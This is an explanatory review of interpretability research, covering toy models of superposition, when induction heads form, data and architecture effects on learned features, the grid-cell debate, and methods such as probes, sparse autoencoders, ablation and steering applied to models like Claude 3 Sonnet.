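The remaining toy model starts with a list of features and asks what a network will do if it has too little room for them. Elhage and co-workers introduced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The input x is a list of n feature values, which the network compresses into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct:

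h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature is absent, with value 0, most of the time, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i matters. The experimenter controls the importance of each feature and how often it is present, and the question is which features the network will store, drop or overlap.

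The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. The network could store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value for the second. If each feature is present with probability p, the loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). Or it could store both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is present, the ReLU function removes the negative value and the reconstruction is perfect. When both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the square of that error averages 1/6. The loss is therefore p²(I₁ + I₂)/6.

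Overlapping is better when

p < 4I₂/(2I₁ + 5I₂).

If the two features are equally important, they should share the space whenever p is below about 0.57. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, they should share it only when p is below 0.16. Elhage and co-workers trained networks of this size and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, giving it its own dimension and overlapping it with another, much as this kind of comparison predicts.

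Larger networks behaved similarly. When features were present most of the time, the network gave each of the m most important ones its own direction and dropped the others. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. With equally important features, the directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers found most of these shapes by looking at trained networks and only later related them to known geometry problems. Even a complete theory of the shapes would not predict which features end up opposite each other, because when features are equally important and independent, only the seed determines this.

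Superposition is one possible reason for polysemantic neurons, though researchers still dispute whether it explains them in real models. To apply the toy model to a language model, we would need to know the language model's features, how often each is present and how much each matters to the loss. The experimenter chooses all of these in the toy model, but in a language model they are part of what we want to predict.

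The simplest version also assumes that features occur independently, which affects the geometry a great deal. Suppose two features always appear together with the same value x. If the network gives both a weight of 1/√2, it stores x√2 and reconstructs both exactly, however common they are. With independent features, the same weights would cause errors, because when one feature appeared alone, the network would reconstruct the other at half the first one's value. So independent features should point in opposite directions if they have to share a dimension, while features that occur together can point the same way.

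Real features are often correlated, as the months are in text. According to Karkada and colleagues (2026), Prieto and co-workers (2026) found that networks trained to compress and reconstruct such data arrange the months in a circle. The networks did this by approximating principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In this arrangement, the overlap between neighbouring months helps the reconstruction. A prediction based only on how common and how important each month was would have given the wrong shape.

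## Experiments that change the data or the design

Researchers can find out by experiment what a feature depends on, even when nobody can calculate the feature. They train many networks that differ only in one respect, such as the length of the training passages, and measure the feature in each. The results can test a prediction made beforehand about how the feature should change. Researchers can also fit a formula to the results and use it to forecast later runs.

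Changing only one thing in an experiment is hard. For example, longer passages contain more repeated phrases, but they also give the network more tokens to learn from at each update. Researchers who study induction heads have had to separate effects like these.

### How an induction head works

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) discovered induction heads by analyzing small trained transformers. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again. The model uses two attention heads to predict "Dursley". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information that "Mrs" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current "Mrs" with this copied information at every earlier position, finds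 a match at "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

A standard transformer of ordinary size needs at least two layers for this. An attention head sets how much information it takes from an earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it, so it can't match a query about "Mrs".

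*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In those with two or more layers, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. That difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The one-layer model formed no induction heads and improved little. The heads also made some predictions worse. When a story that had twice mentioned "Mrs Dursley" mentioned "Mrs Potter" for the first time, a model predicted "Potter" less well than it had before the heads formed.

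Olsson and colleagues then used the mechanism to make a prediction. They changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of a position's own key and the one before it,

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now contain information about "Mrs" without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads are behind the improvement, one-layer models with this change should improve too, and deeper models might improve sooner. Both happened. The researchers made this prediction from the architecture before training the altered models, although they knew the mechanism only because they had already found it in other trained networks. They also caution that other mechanisms may contribute in large models.

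### When induction heads form

Apart from a few trained on a different dataset, those models were all trained on the same tokens in the same order, so we can learn little from them about how the timing depends on the training settings. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size B (the number of passages the model processes in each update) and the context size C (the length of a passage in tokens).

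To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This score stays flat early in training, then climbs steeply and levels off. They took the start of the climb as the moment of formation, and found that the number of training tokens up to that point is approximately

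N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For B = 16 and C = 1024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, so induction heads should form after about 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16 × 1024 = 16,384 tokens each. Three networks with these settings and different random seeds took about 3,200 updates on average, or 53 million tokens. According to the formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after 23 per cent fewer updates but 55 per cent more tokens.

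Across 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no measurable difference. For the Pythia models, a public family trained with B = 1024 and C = 2048, the formula gives about 820 million tokens whether the model has 70 million weights or 6.9 billion.

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the 13.26 and the two exponents to the same 35 models, so the high correlation shows mainly that a formula of this shape fits them well. In a stricter test, they fitted the constants to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, repeating this until they had predicted all 35. The formula then explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in the number of updates.

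The constants are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers refitted the formula to six combinations of settings, the exponents were about 0.53 and 0.41, and the prediction for B = 16 and C = 1024 rose to 57 million tokens. No theory explains these values, and changing the vocabulary would probably change them. The formula may also fail for very long contexts, where the heads formed later than expected in some runs.

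### Whether they form at all

The formula predicts a time at which induction heads will form even for networks that never form them. With B = 16 and C = 16, it predicts that they will appear after about 9 million tokens. But Aoyama and colleagues found none in networks with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, even after a billion tokens of training. More than 95 per cent of passages that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would almost never have a repetition to use.

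To separate repetition from length, the researchers fixed the context at 64 tokens and selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them grow faster once they had started, but had no clear effect on when they started. The timing therefore seems to depend on how many tokens the model processes per update.

They then measured repetition in more detail, with two statistics calculated from a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of them, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

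The researchers generated artificial text with 60 combinations of these values, using word-pair statistics from real text, and trained a network on each. Reliability mattered more than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values swapped they didn't, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

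reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

If half of all tokens are repeats, a reliability of about 0.20 is enough, but if only one token in a hundred is a repeat, the reliability has to be about 0.89.

Near the boundary, other properties of the text also matter. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed in only one of several artificial languages, the one with a few very common words, many rare ones, and groups of words that behaved alike. If the next token didn't depend on the current one at all, the attention score showed no induction heads even when both statistics were 0.9. One could use the boundary to forecast whether a new text will produce induction heads, but its constants also come from trained networks, all small and with contexts of 64 tokens.

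### Deriving the formation time

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network receives a list of items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is.

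In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches, and one copies that label to the output. Together they form an induction head. The researchers then let only these three numbers vary and proved that the time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

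This result seems to contradict the fitted formula, but the two describe different tasks. Doubling the context quadruples the derived formation time, but cuts the number of updates by about 35 per cent in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. In the derivation, the network gives one answer per list, so a longer list only makes the right label harder to find. In ordinary text, a longer passage also gives the network more tokens to predict and more repeated pairs to learn from. So someone who knew only that the context would be doubled could not predict whether formation would speed up or slow down.

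### Which of several features a network learns

Several features often predict the correct label equally well. If every triangle in the training images is red, a network can recognise triangles by their shape or by their colour. Hermann and Lampinen studied such cases in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours.

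Hermann and Lampinen first trained probes on the activity of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose weights were still random. The probes could decode colour very accurately, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. The researchers then trained the networks on images in which two of these properties always went together. Afterwards, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In some layers, the less decodable property of the pair was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

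Probing an untrained network therefore takes little computation and can forecast which feature the network will rely on more after training. The evidence from these images is limited, because the researchers compared only two pairs of features, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. However, the order was the same in both architectures, and a very different task gave a similar result. Its input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a harder one that needs a nonlinear calculation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the hard one. Probes of the untrained network had also favoured the easy feature.

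The ranking may not hold for other images. It places shape above texture, but Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, classified objects by texture rather than shape. Anyone predicting which features a network will learn would therefore need to probe the untrained network with images like those it will be trained on.

Simplicity also affects the order in which a network learns. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a task in which each prompt contains several points that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must apply that rule to a new input. The training rules come from a fixed pool. A model can fit a rule to the points, which also works for rules outside the pool, or it can memorise the pool and choose the rules that fit the points best.

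Turnbull and Simon calculated how learning proceeds in a kernel machine, a model that, like a network in the lazy regime, learns no new features. It learns simple terms first. Once it has learned terms up to degree three (products of up to three input values), it approximates the general method. Learning more complicated terms then makes it memorise instead. These later terms depend on finer statistics of the pool than its average and covariance, so Turnbull and Simon predicted that removing those finer statistics, while keeping the same number of rules, would delay memorising. Removing them did delay memorising substantially in transformers, which do learn features. The calculation therefore correctly predicted how a change in the data would affect the model's behaviour, but not how it would affect any particular feature.

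### Directions that a residual network misses

Where a feature lies in the input can also make it easy or hard to learn. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, showed this with points in a space of many dimensions. In one plane, the points of two classes form two circles, one inside the other, and the remaining dimensions contain only noise. A plain fully connected network can learn to separate the circles whichever way the plane is turned. ResNet18 is a much larger image network with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. It usually fails when the plane has a random orientation.

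In one comparison, two datasets shared one axis of the plane and differed only in the other axis. ResNet18 learned to separate the circles in one dataset, regardless of its starting weights. In the other dataset, it fitted the noise in the training examples and failed on new examples.

A network's design can prevent it from responding to some directions in its input. Suppose that an image has four pixels in a ring, and that a network slides a linear filter around the ring and averages the results. If the filter multiplies one pixel by a and the next by b, then adds them, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an average of a + b. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a − b and b − a in turn, which average to zero whatever a and b are, so training can't make the network respond to it. Real image networks are less restricted because they are nonlinear and have many layers, but they still respond to some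 directions much more than to others.

Movahedi and colleagues measured this preference with the table

G = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

taken over random starting weights and random inputs. The neural feature ansatz uses a similar table, but that one requires the trained network, whereas G requires only the architecture. For a plain network, G treats all directions equally. With S for the covariance of the training data, the researchers proposed that a network's sensitivity to its inputs at first changes in proportion to GSG, so that directions missing from G hardly change. They proved this for a simple convolutional network with one linear hidden layer, and it remains a conjecture for deeper ones.

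One experiment tested the idea on photographs by relabelling a standard set of small images so that the correct label depended on a single direction in pixel space. It repeated this for many directions, from those with the largest values in GSG to those with the smallest. The smaller the value, the worse the networks did on new images, although they all fitted their training images perfectly. This held for ResNet18, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer.

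The result also limits the rule that networks learn simple features over complicated ones. When the researchers trained networks on data that could be classified by either a linear feature or a more complicated one, the networks used the linear feature as long as it lay in a favoured direction. As the researchers moved the linear feature to less favoured directions, the networks gradually switched to the complicated one. The features a network will miss can therefore be partly predicted from its architecture, but nobody knows which directions matter for natural categories.

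### The dispute over grid cells

About 20 years ago, neuroscientists found cells in rodents' brains that become active whenever the animal reaches any point in a hexagonal lattice. These grid cells help the animal track its position by adding up its movements, which is called path integration. If networks trained on path integration developed the same pattern, one might conclude that the task alone is enough to predict it.

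*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the attempts to show this. In 2018, Banino and co-workers reported grid-like units in a large network trained to navigate. Around the same time, Cueva and Wei found them in smaller networks trained to report their coordinates, although many of the grids were square. Sorscher and co-workers later questioned whether the units found by Banino's group were any more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher's group also obtained hexagonal grids by training networks to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location.

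In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that these results depended on particular design choices. Sorscher and co-workers replied, and Schaeffer and co-workers answered the reply twice. Much of the argument is about the shape of the simulated place cells' responses. Sorscher and co-workers had used a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one. Many shapes that are more realistic, such as a simple bump, don't produce grids in this set-up.

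The mathematics explains why. Any pattern of activity across a room is a sum of waves. In a simple bump, the longest waves are the strongest, so no particular spacing stands out. Subtracting a wider bump removes the longest waves. If the bumps have widths σ and 2σ and equal volume, the strength of the wave with frequency k is

e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−2σ²k²),

which is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ. With σ = 10 centimetres, the strongest waves are about 65 centimetres long. The network represents these waves best, and the requirement that activity can't be negative turns the resulting pattern from a square grid into a hexagonal one.

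Theorists can predict a hexagonal grid and its approximate spacing if they know what the network has to output, but not from path integration alone. Researchers also already knew what grid cells looked like, and could adjust the design until grid cells appeared.

Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for particular settings a decisive objection, because the brain might use those settings. They are more concerned that a simple bump fits real place cells better than a difference of Gaussians does. They also point out that path integration affects how the grids line up. The grids of different units fall into two groups, rotated by 30 degrees from each other, when networks only have to represent position, but they all align, as they do in animals, when networks also have to track movement.

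They conclude from the whole literature that grid cells reliably appear in networks that track movement, represent position and have low, non-negative activity. Both have proposed models in this debate, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear exactly which conditions are necessary. Most of the networks also develop a single family of grids with one spacing, whereas an animal has several.

A theory could correctly predict that a network will learn grid units and still be wrong about what they do. In some of these networks, units that respond in parallel bands do the path integration, and the networks can still track their position without the grid units. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) also reports grid-like activity in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, so such activity is not good evidence that a network navigates.

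### Choosing data to produce a feature

If researchers know how a feature depends on the data, they can try to choose data that will produce the feature they want. Wang and Murfet (2026) developed a method for this in *Patterning*. It uses susceptibility, which measures how much a part of the network would respond to slightly more training on a particular token in its context.

To estimate it, they take a trained network and randomly vary the weights of one part, such as an attention head, while holding the others fixed. If the loss on a token rises especially sharply whenever the overall loss rises, predicting that token depends heavily on that part. Doing this for many parts and tokens gives a table χ. For small changes in the data, Δh, the change in the network's structure is approximately

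Δμ = χ Δh,

and inverting χ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired Δμ. For example, suppose that one structure changes by 2 units for each unit of extra weight on repeated phrases, and another by 0.5 units for each unit of extra weight on word endings. Changing the first by 1 unit then takes 0.5 units of extra weight, and changing the second by 1 unit takes 2.

Wang and Murfet tested this on a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. One of the strongest patterns in its table linked the induction heads to a set of tokens, many of which were in rare biological terms that had already appeared in the same passage. They retrained the model with these tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four random seeds for each weighting. Induction heads almost never formed at zero weight, and they formed earlier and were stronger as the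 weight increased. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head, while those with four times the weight often had three. Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of these changes before retraining, but not their size.

The other test was harder, because it involved a choice between two algorithms. The networks had to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. A network could check the nesting, or it could check only that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string "())(" passes the second check but is not correctly nested. The training data contained no such strings, so both rules gave perfect answers in training. The researchers then tested the networks on such strings to find out which rule each had learned.

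According to the theory behind the method, which solution the network learns depends on the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work. If two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by Δλ, the odds of learning the one with the lower coefficient are roughly n^Δλ to 1 after n training examples. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 makes the odds 100 to 1. This assumes that gradient descent reaches solutions with the same odds as Bayesian inference, which nobody has proved in general.

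Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks to find strings that should raise the coefficient of one rule more than the other. "Almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, should make the nesting rule less likely. "Almost equal" strings, which come close to having equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, should make the counting rule less likely. They added strings of each type to the training data and trained 100 new networks on each version:

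| Training data | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The score is close to 1 for a network that checks the nesting and close to 0 for one that only counts. The "almost nested" strings therefore made all 100 networks learn to count, while the "almost equal" strings made more of them learn to check the nesting.

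Both changes went in the predicted direction, but only the "almost nested" strings worked for the predicted reason. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but they lowered the coefficients of both rules, and the nesting rule's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that this may be because the method assumes very small changes to the data, and theirs were not small.

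## Methods for finding features after training

Aoyama and colleagues could measure when induction heads form because they already knew what an induction head does and had a score that detects one. Most features have no such score, so researchers first have to find them in a trained network. The methods for doing this differ in how much researchers must guess in advance about which features the network contains.

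Testing a prediction also depends on these methods, which check whether the predicted feature formed. If a method misses features or finds ones that training did not create, it can make a good theory look wrong or a bad one look right.

### Probes

Probes require the most guessing. The researcher chooses a property, such as whether a passage is about cats, and records the network's activations h on passages that have the property and on passages that don't. Fitting the probe means finding weights w and a constant b that make

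w · h + b

positive for passages about cats and negative for the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, describes an even simpler version, which averages the activations from many contexts involving cats. If a network has three neurons and the average is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the cat direction consists of 0.8 of neuron 1 and 0.35 of neuron 3.

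A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for, and it may find information that the network never uses. Suppose a network's output is three times the activation of neuron 1, and neuron 2 varies with the colour of the image. A probe can decode the colour perfectly from neuron 2, but changing neuron 2 would not change the output.

A probe can also detect a feature that training didn't create. Hermann and Lampinen's probes could decode colour from image networks whose weights were still random. To find out what training added, researchers have to fit the same kind of probe to the untrained network and compare the results.

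### What activates a neuron

Researchers can also start from a neuron, without naming a property in advance. For image networks, they can use feature visualisation. They start with an image of random noise, calculate how changing each pixel would change the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the activation. Text can't be changed gradually in this way, so researchers who study language models usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most.

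Both methods show only what activates the neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on ten passages about bridges and at 2 on 10,000 passages about other things. The top ten examples are all about bridges, but more than 99 per cent of the neuron's total activity comes from the other passages. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were often disappointed in this way. They might think a feature meant "God" and then discover that it also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

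Top examples can also make a neuron seem to detect more unrelated things than it does. Researchers long cited a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, as a typical polysemantic neuron because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nick Cammarata, who helped make such neurons famous, now argues that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped outline, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. If he is right, the neuron detects a single shape, and people missed it because they described the examples by the objects in them.

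### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many features lie along directions that combine several neurons, and describing neurons one by one would miss them. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without being told what they should mean. It has two layers. For an activation x, the encoder calculates how active each feature is,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the active features,

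x′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the list of all the directions is called the dictionary. It usually contains many more directions than the activation has numbers, to allow for superposition. Gradient descent adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to reduce the average of

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The squared distance ‖x − x′‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many features are active at once. Multiplying each activity by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activities and stretching the directions.

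A dictionary of three features for a layer of two neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, with c = 0 and λ = 0.1. Suppose that training has produced this encoder:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 1.5x₁)
f₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

For the activation (3, 4), the encoder gives 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The dictionary could also have rebuilt (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but the loss would have been 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Having a direction for (0.6, 0.8) therefore lowers the loss if the network often produces activations along it. For (3, 3.5), which lies slightly off that direction, the encoder gives 0, 0 and 4.5, and the decoder returns (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.10 and the penalty is 0.45, so the loss is 0.55.

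In sparse dictionary learning, the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the sparsity weight λ, but doesn't have to specify what each feature means. The method assumes that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time.

### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first tried dictionary learning on a small one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The researchers took activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

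On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, called dead features, made up about 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another feature was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The researchers tested other inputs to find out what it represented. The feature was active on the same mistake in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. They concluded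 that it represents a wide range of errors in code.

This kind of investigation isn't practical for millions of features. For a few of them, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 pieces of activating text matched the proposed description, on a scale from 0 to 3. Text that strongly activated a feature matched well, but text that weakly activated it often didn't. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Testing whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears was harder, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

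Most of these features would have been hard to find by examining neurons. In a random sample of them, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

### Rare concepts and split features

Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. To see what determines which concepts get a feature, they examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. What mattered was how often a concept appeared in the text. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if its frequency was above a threshold, which was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

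| Dictionary | Live features | A feature is likely if the concept appears at least about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

This fitted forecast suggests that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features.

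However, this forecast is about the dictionary rather than Sonnet. All three dictionaries describe the same model, yet a concept that appears once in 8 million tokens can be missing from the middle dictionary and present in the largest. Sonnet may well represent common concepts more distinctly too, but the researchers couldn't tell, because they had trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's training data. A dictionary can also capture a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

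Dictionary size also affects how specific the features are. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. The two larger dictionaries had features for earthquakes, but no similar feature was found near the San Francisco feature in the smallest. Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can also contain different features. A prediction of "a San Francisco feature" made before training would therefore match one dictionary exactly and another only roughly, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

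### Dictionaries of random networks

Finding thousands of features with clear descriptions in a dictionary does not show that the network learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they studied the trained weights, the random starting weights, and versions that replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these versions kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

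To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from examples. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained network, while the control was near chance. Standard measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which is consistent with earlier work where such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

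The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still turns every occurrence of "bridge" into similar activity, and any particular word is rare. A sparse autoencoder can therefore give "bridge" its own feature, and the description "active on the word bridge" will score well. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether random networks only preserve this sparse structure or add to it.

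The entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread equally over eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but stayed low in random networks.

A good description of a feature doesn't establish that training created it. If the feature is also present at random weights, we can predict it before training by examining the untrained network, but we would be predicting a property of the text and the architecture. The Sonnet features that respond to a bridge in several languages and in photographs are much harder to explain this way, because these inputs have few or no tokens in common. For a feature that responds to a single word, a comparison with the untrained network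 is essential.

### Are dictionaries necessary?

Cammarata thinks researchers turned to dictionaries for the wrong reason. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit estimated that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

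He explains apparently unrelated responses as offshoots that neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 challenge the toy model of superposition. He trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones learned coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated features. He also says ordinary improvements to the architecture made almost every neuron in its last layer easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. If this holds up, the architecture strongly affects whether features line up with neurons, and that alignment might be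 predictable before training.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools and different standards. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to consider. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison.

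Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that neurons could mean something else in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan that can't be identified from either neuron alone.

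There is some evidence that weak activations matter little. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a follow-up in which Cammarata's company, Goodfire, removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. But the loss is an average, so weak activations could still be important in the rare cases that Nanda worries about.

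### Changing the activity

None of these methods can establish that a network uses a feature. For that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

In activation patching, researchers run the network on two prompts and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can copy the activity of one layer at one token from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that activity carries the information that decides the answer. Researchers must choose the two prompts, and the result applies only to what differs between them.

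Researchers can use a dictionary to set a single feature to zero, which is called ablation. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how much each feature raised the score of "sad" compared with "happy". The two most important features represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Two of the most active features represented the word "alone" and the "be" in "want to be", but they were less useful for explaining the answer. A feature can therefore be very active without mattering much to the output.

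Ablating every feature separately takes a lot of computation, but a gradient gives a quick estimate. If g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores with respect to the activity, removing feature i should lower that difference by about

fᵢ (dᵢ · g).

In Templeton and colleagues' examples, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the real effects of ablation.

Steering turns a feature up instead. When Templeton and colleagues raised the feature for code errors to three times its highest normal value, Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they made the feature strongly negative, Sonnet responded to a faulty program with the output that the program would have produced without the fault. In a public demonstration called *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the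 model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

These experiments provide much better evidence than descriptions do, but they can also mislead. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, a level the network never reaches by itself. The result therefore shows what the feature can do, but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers. Ablation can make a feature seem less important than it is, because if two features do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.

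### Tracing a computation

Some answers need several steps. To complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a model has to identify California from the player's name, then Sacramento as its capital. For prompts like this, Templeton and colleagues found active features for some of the expected intermediate results, but this doesn't show how the features are connected.

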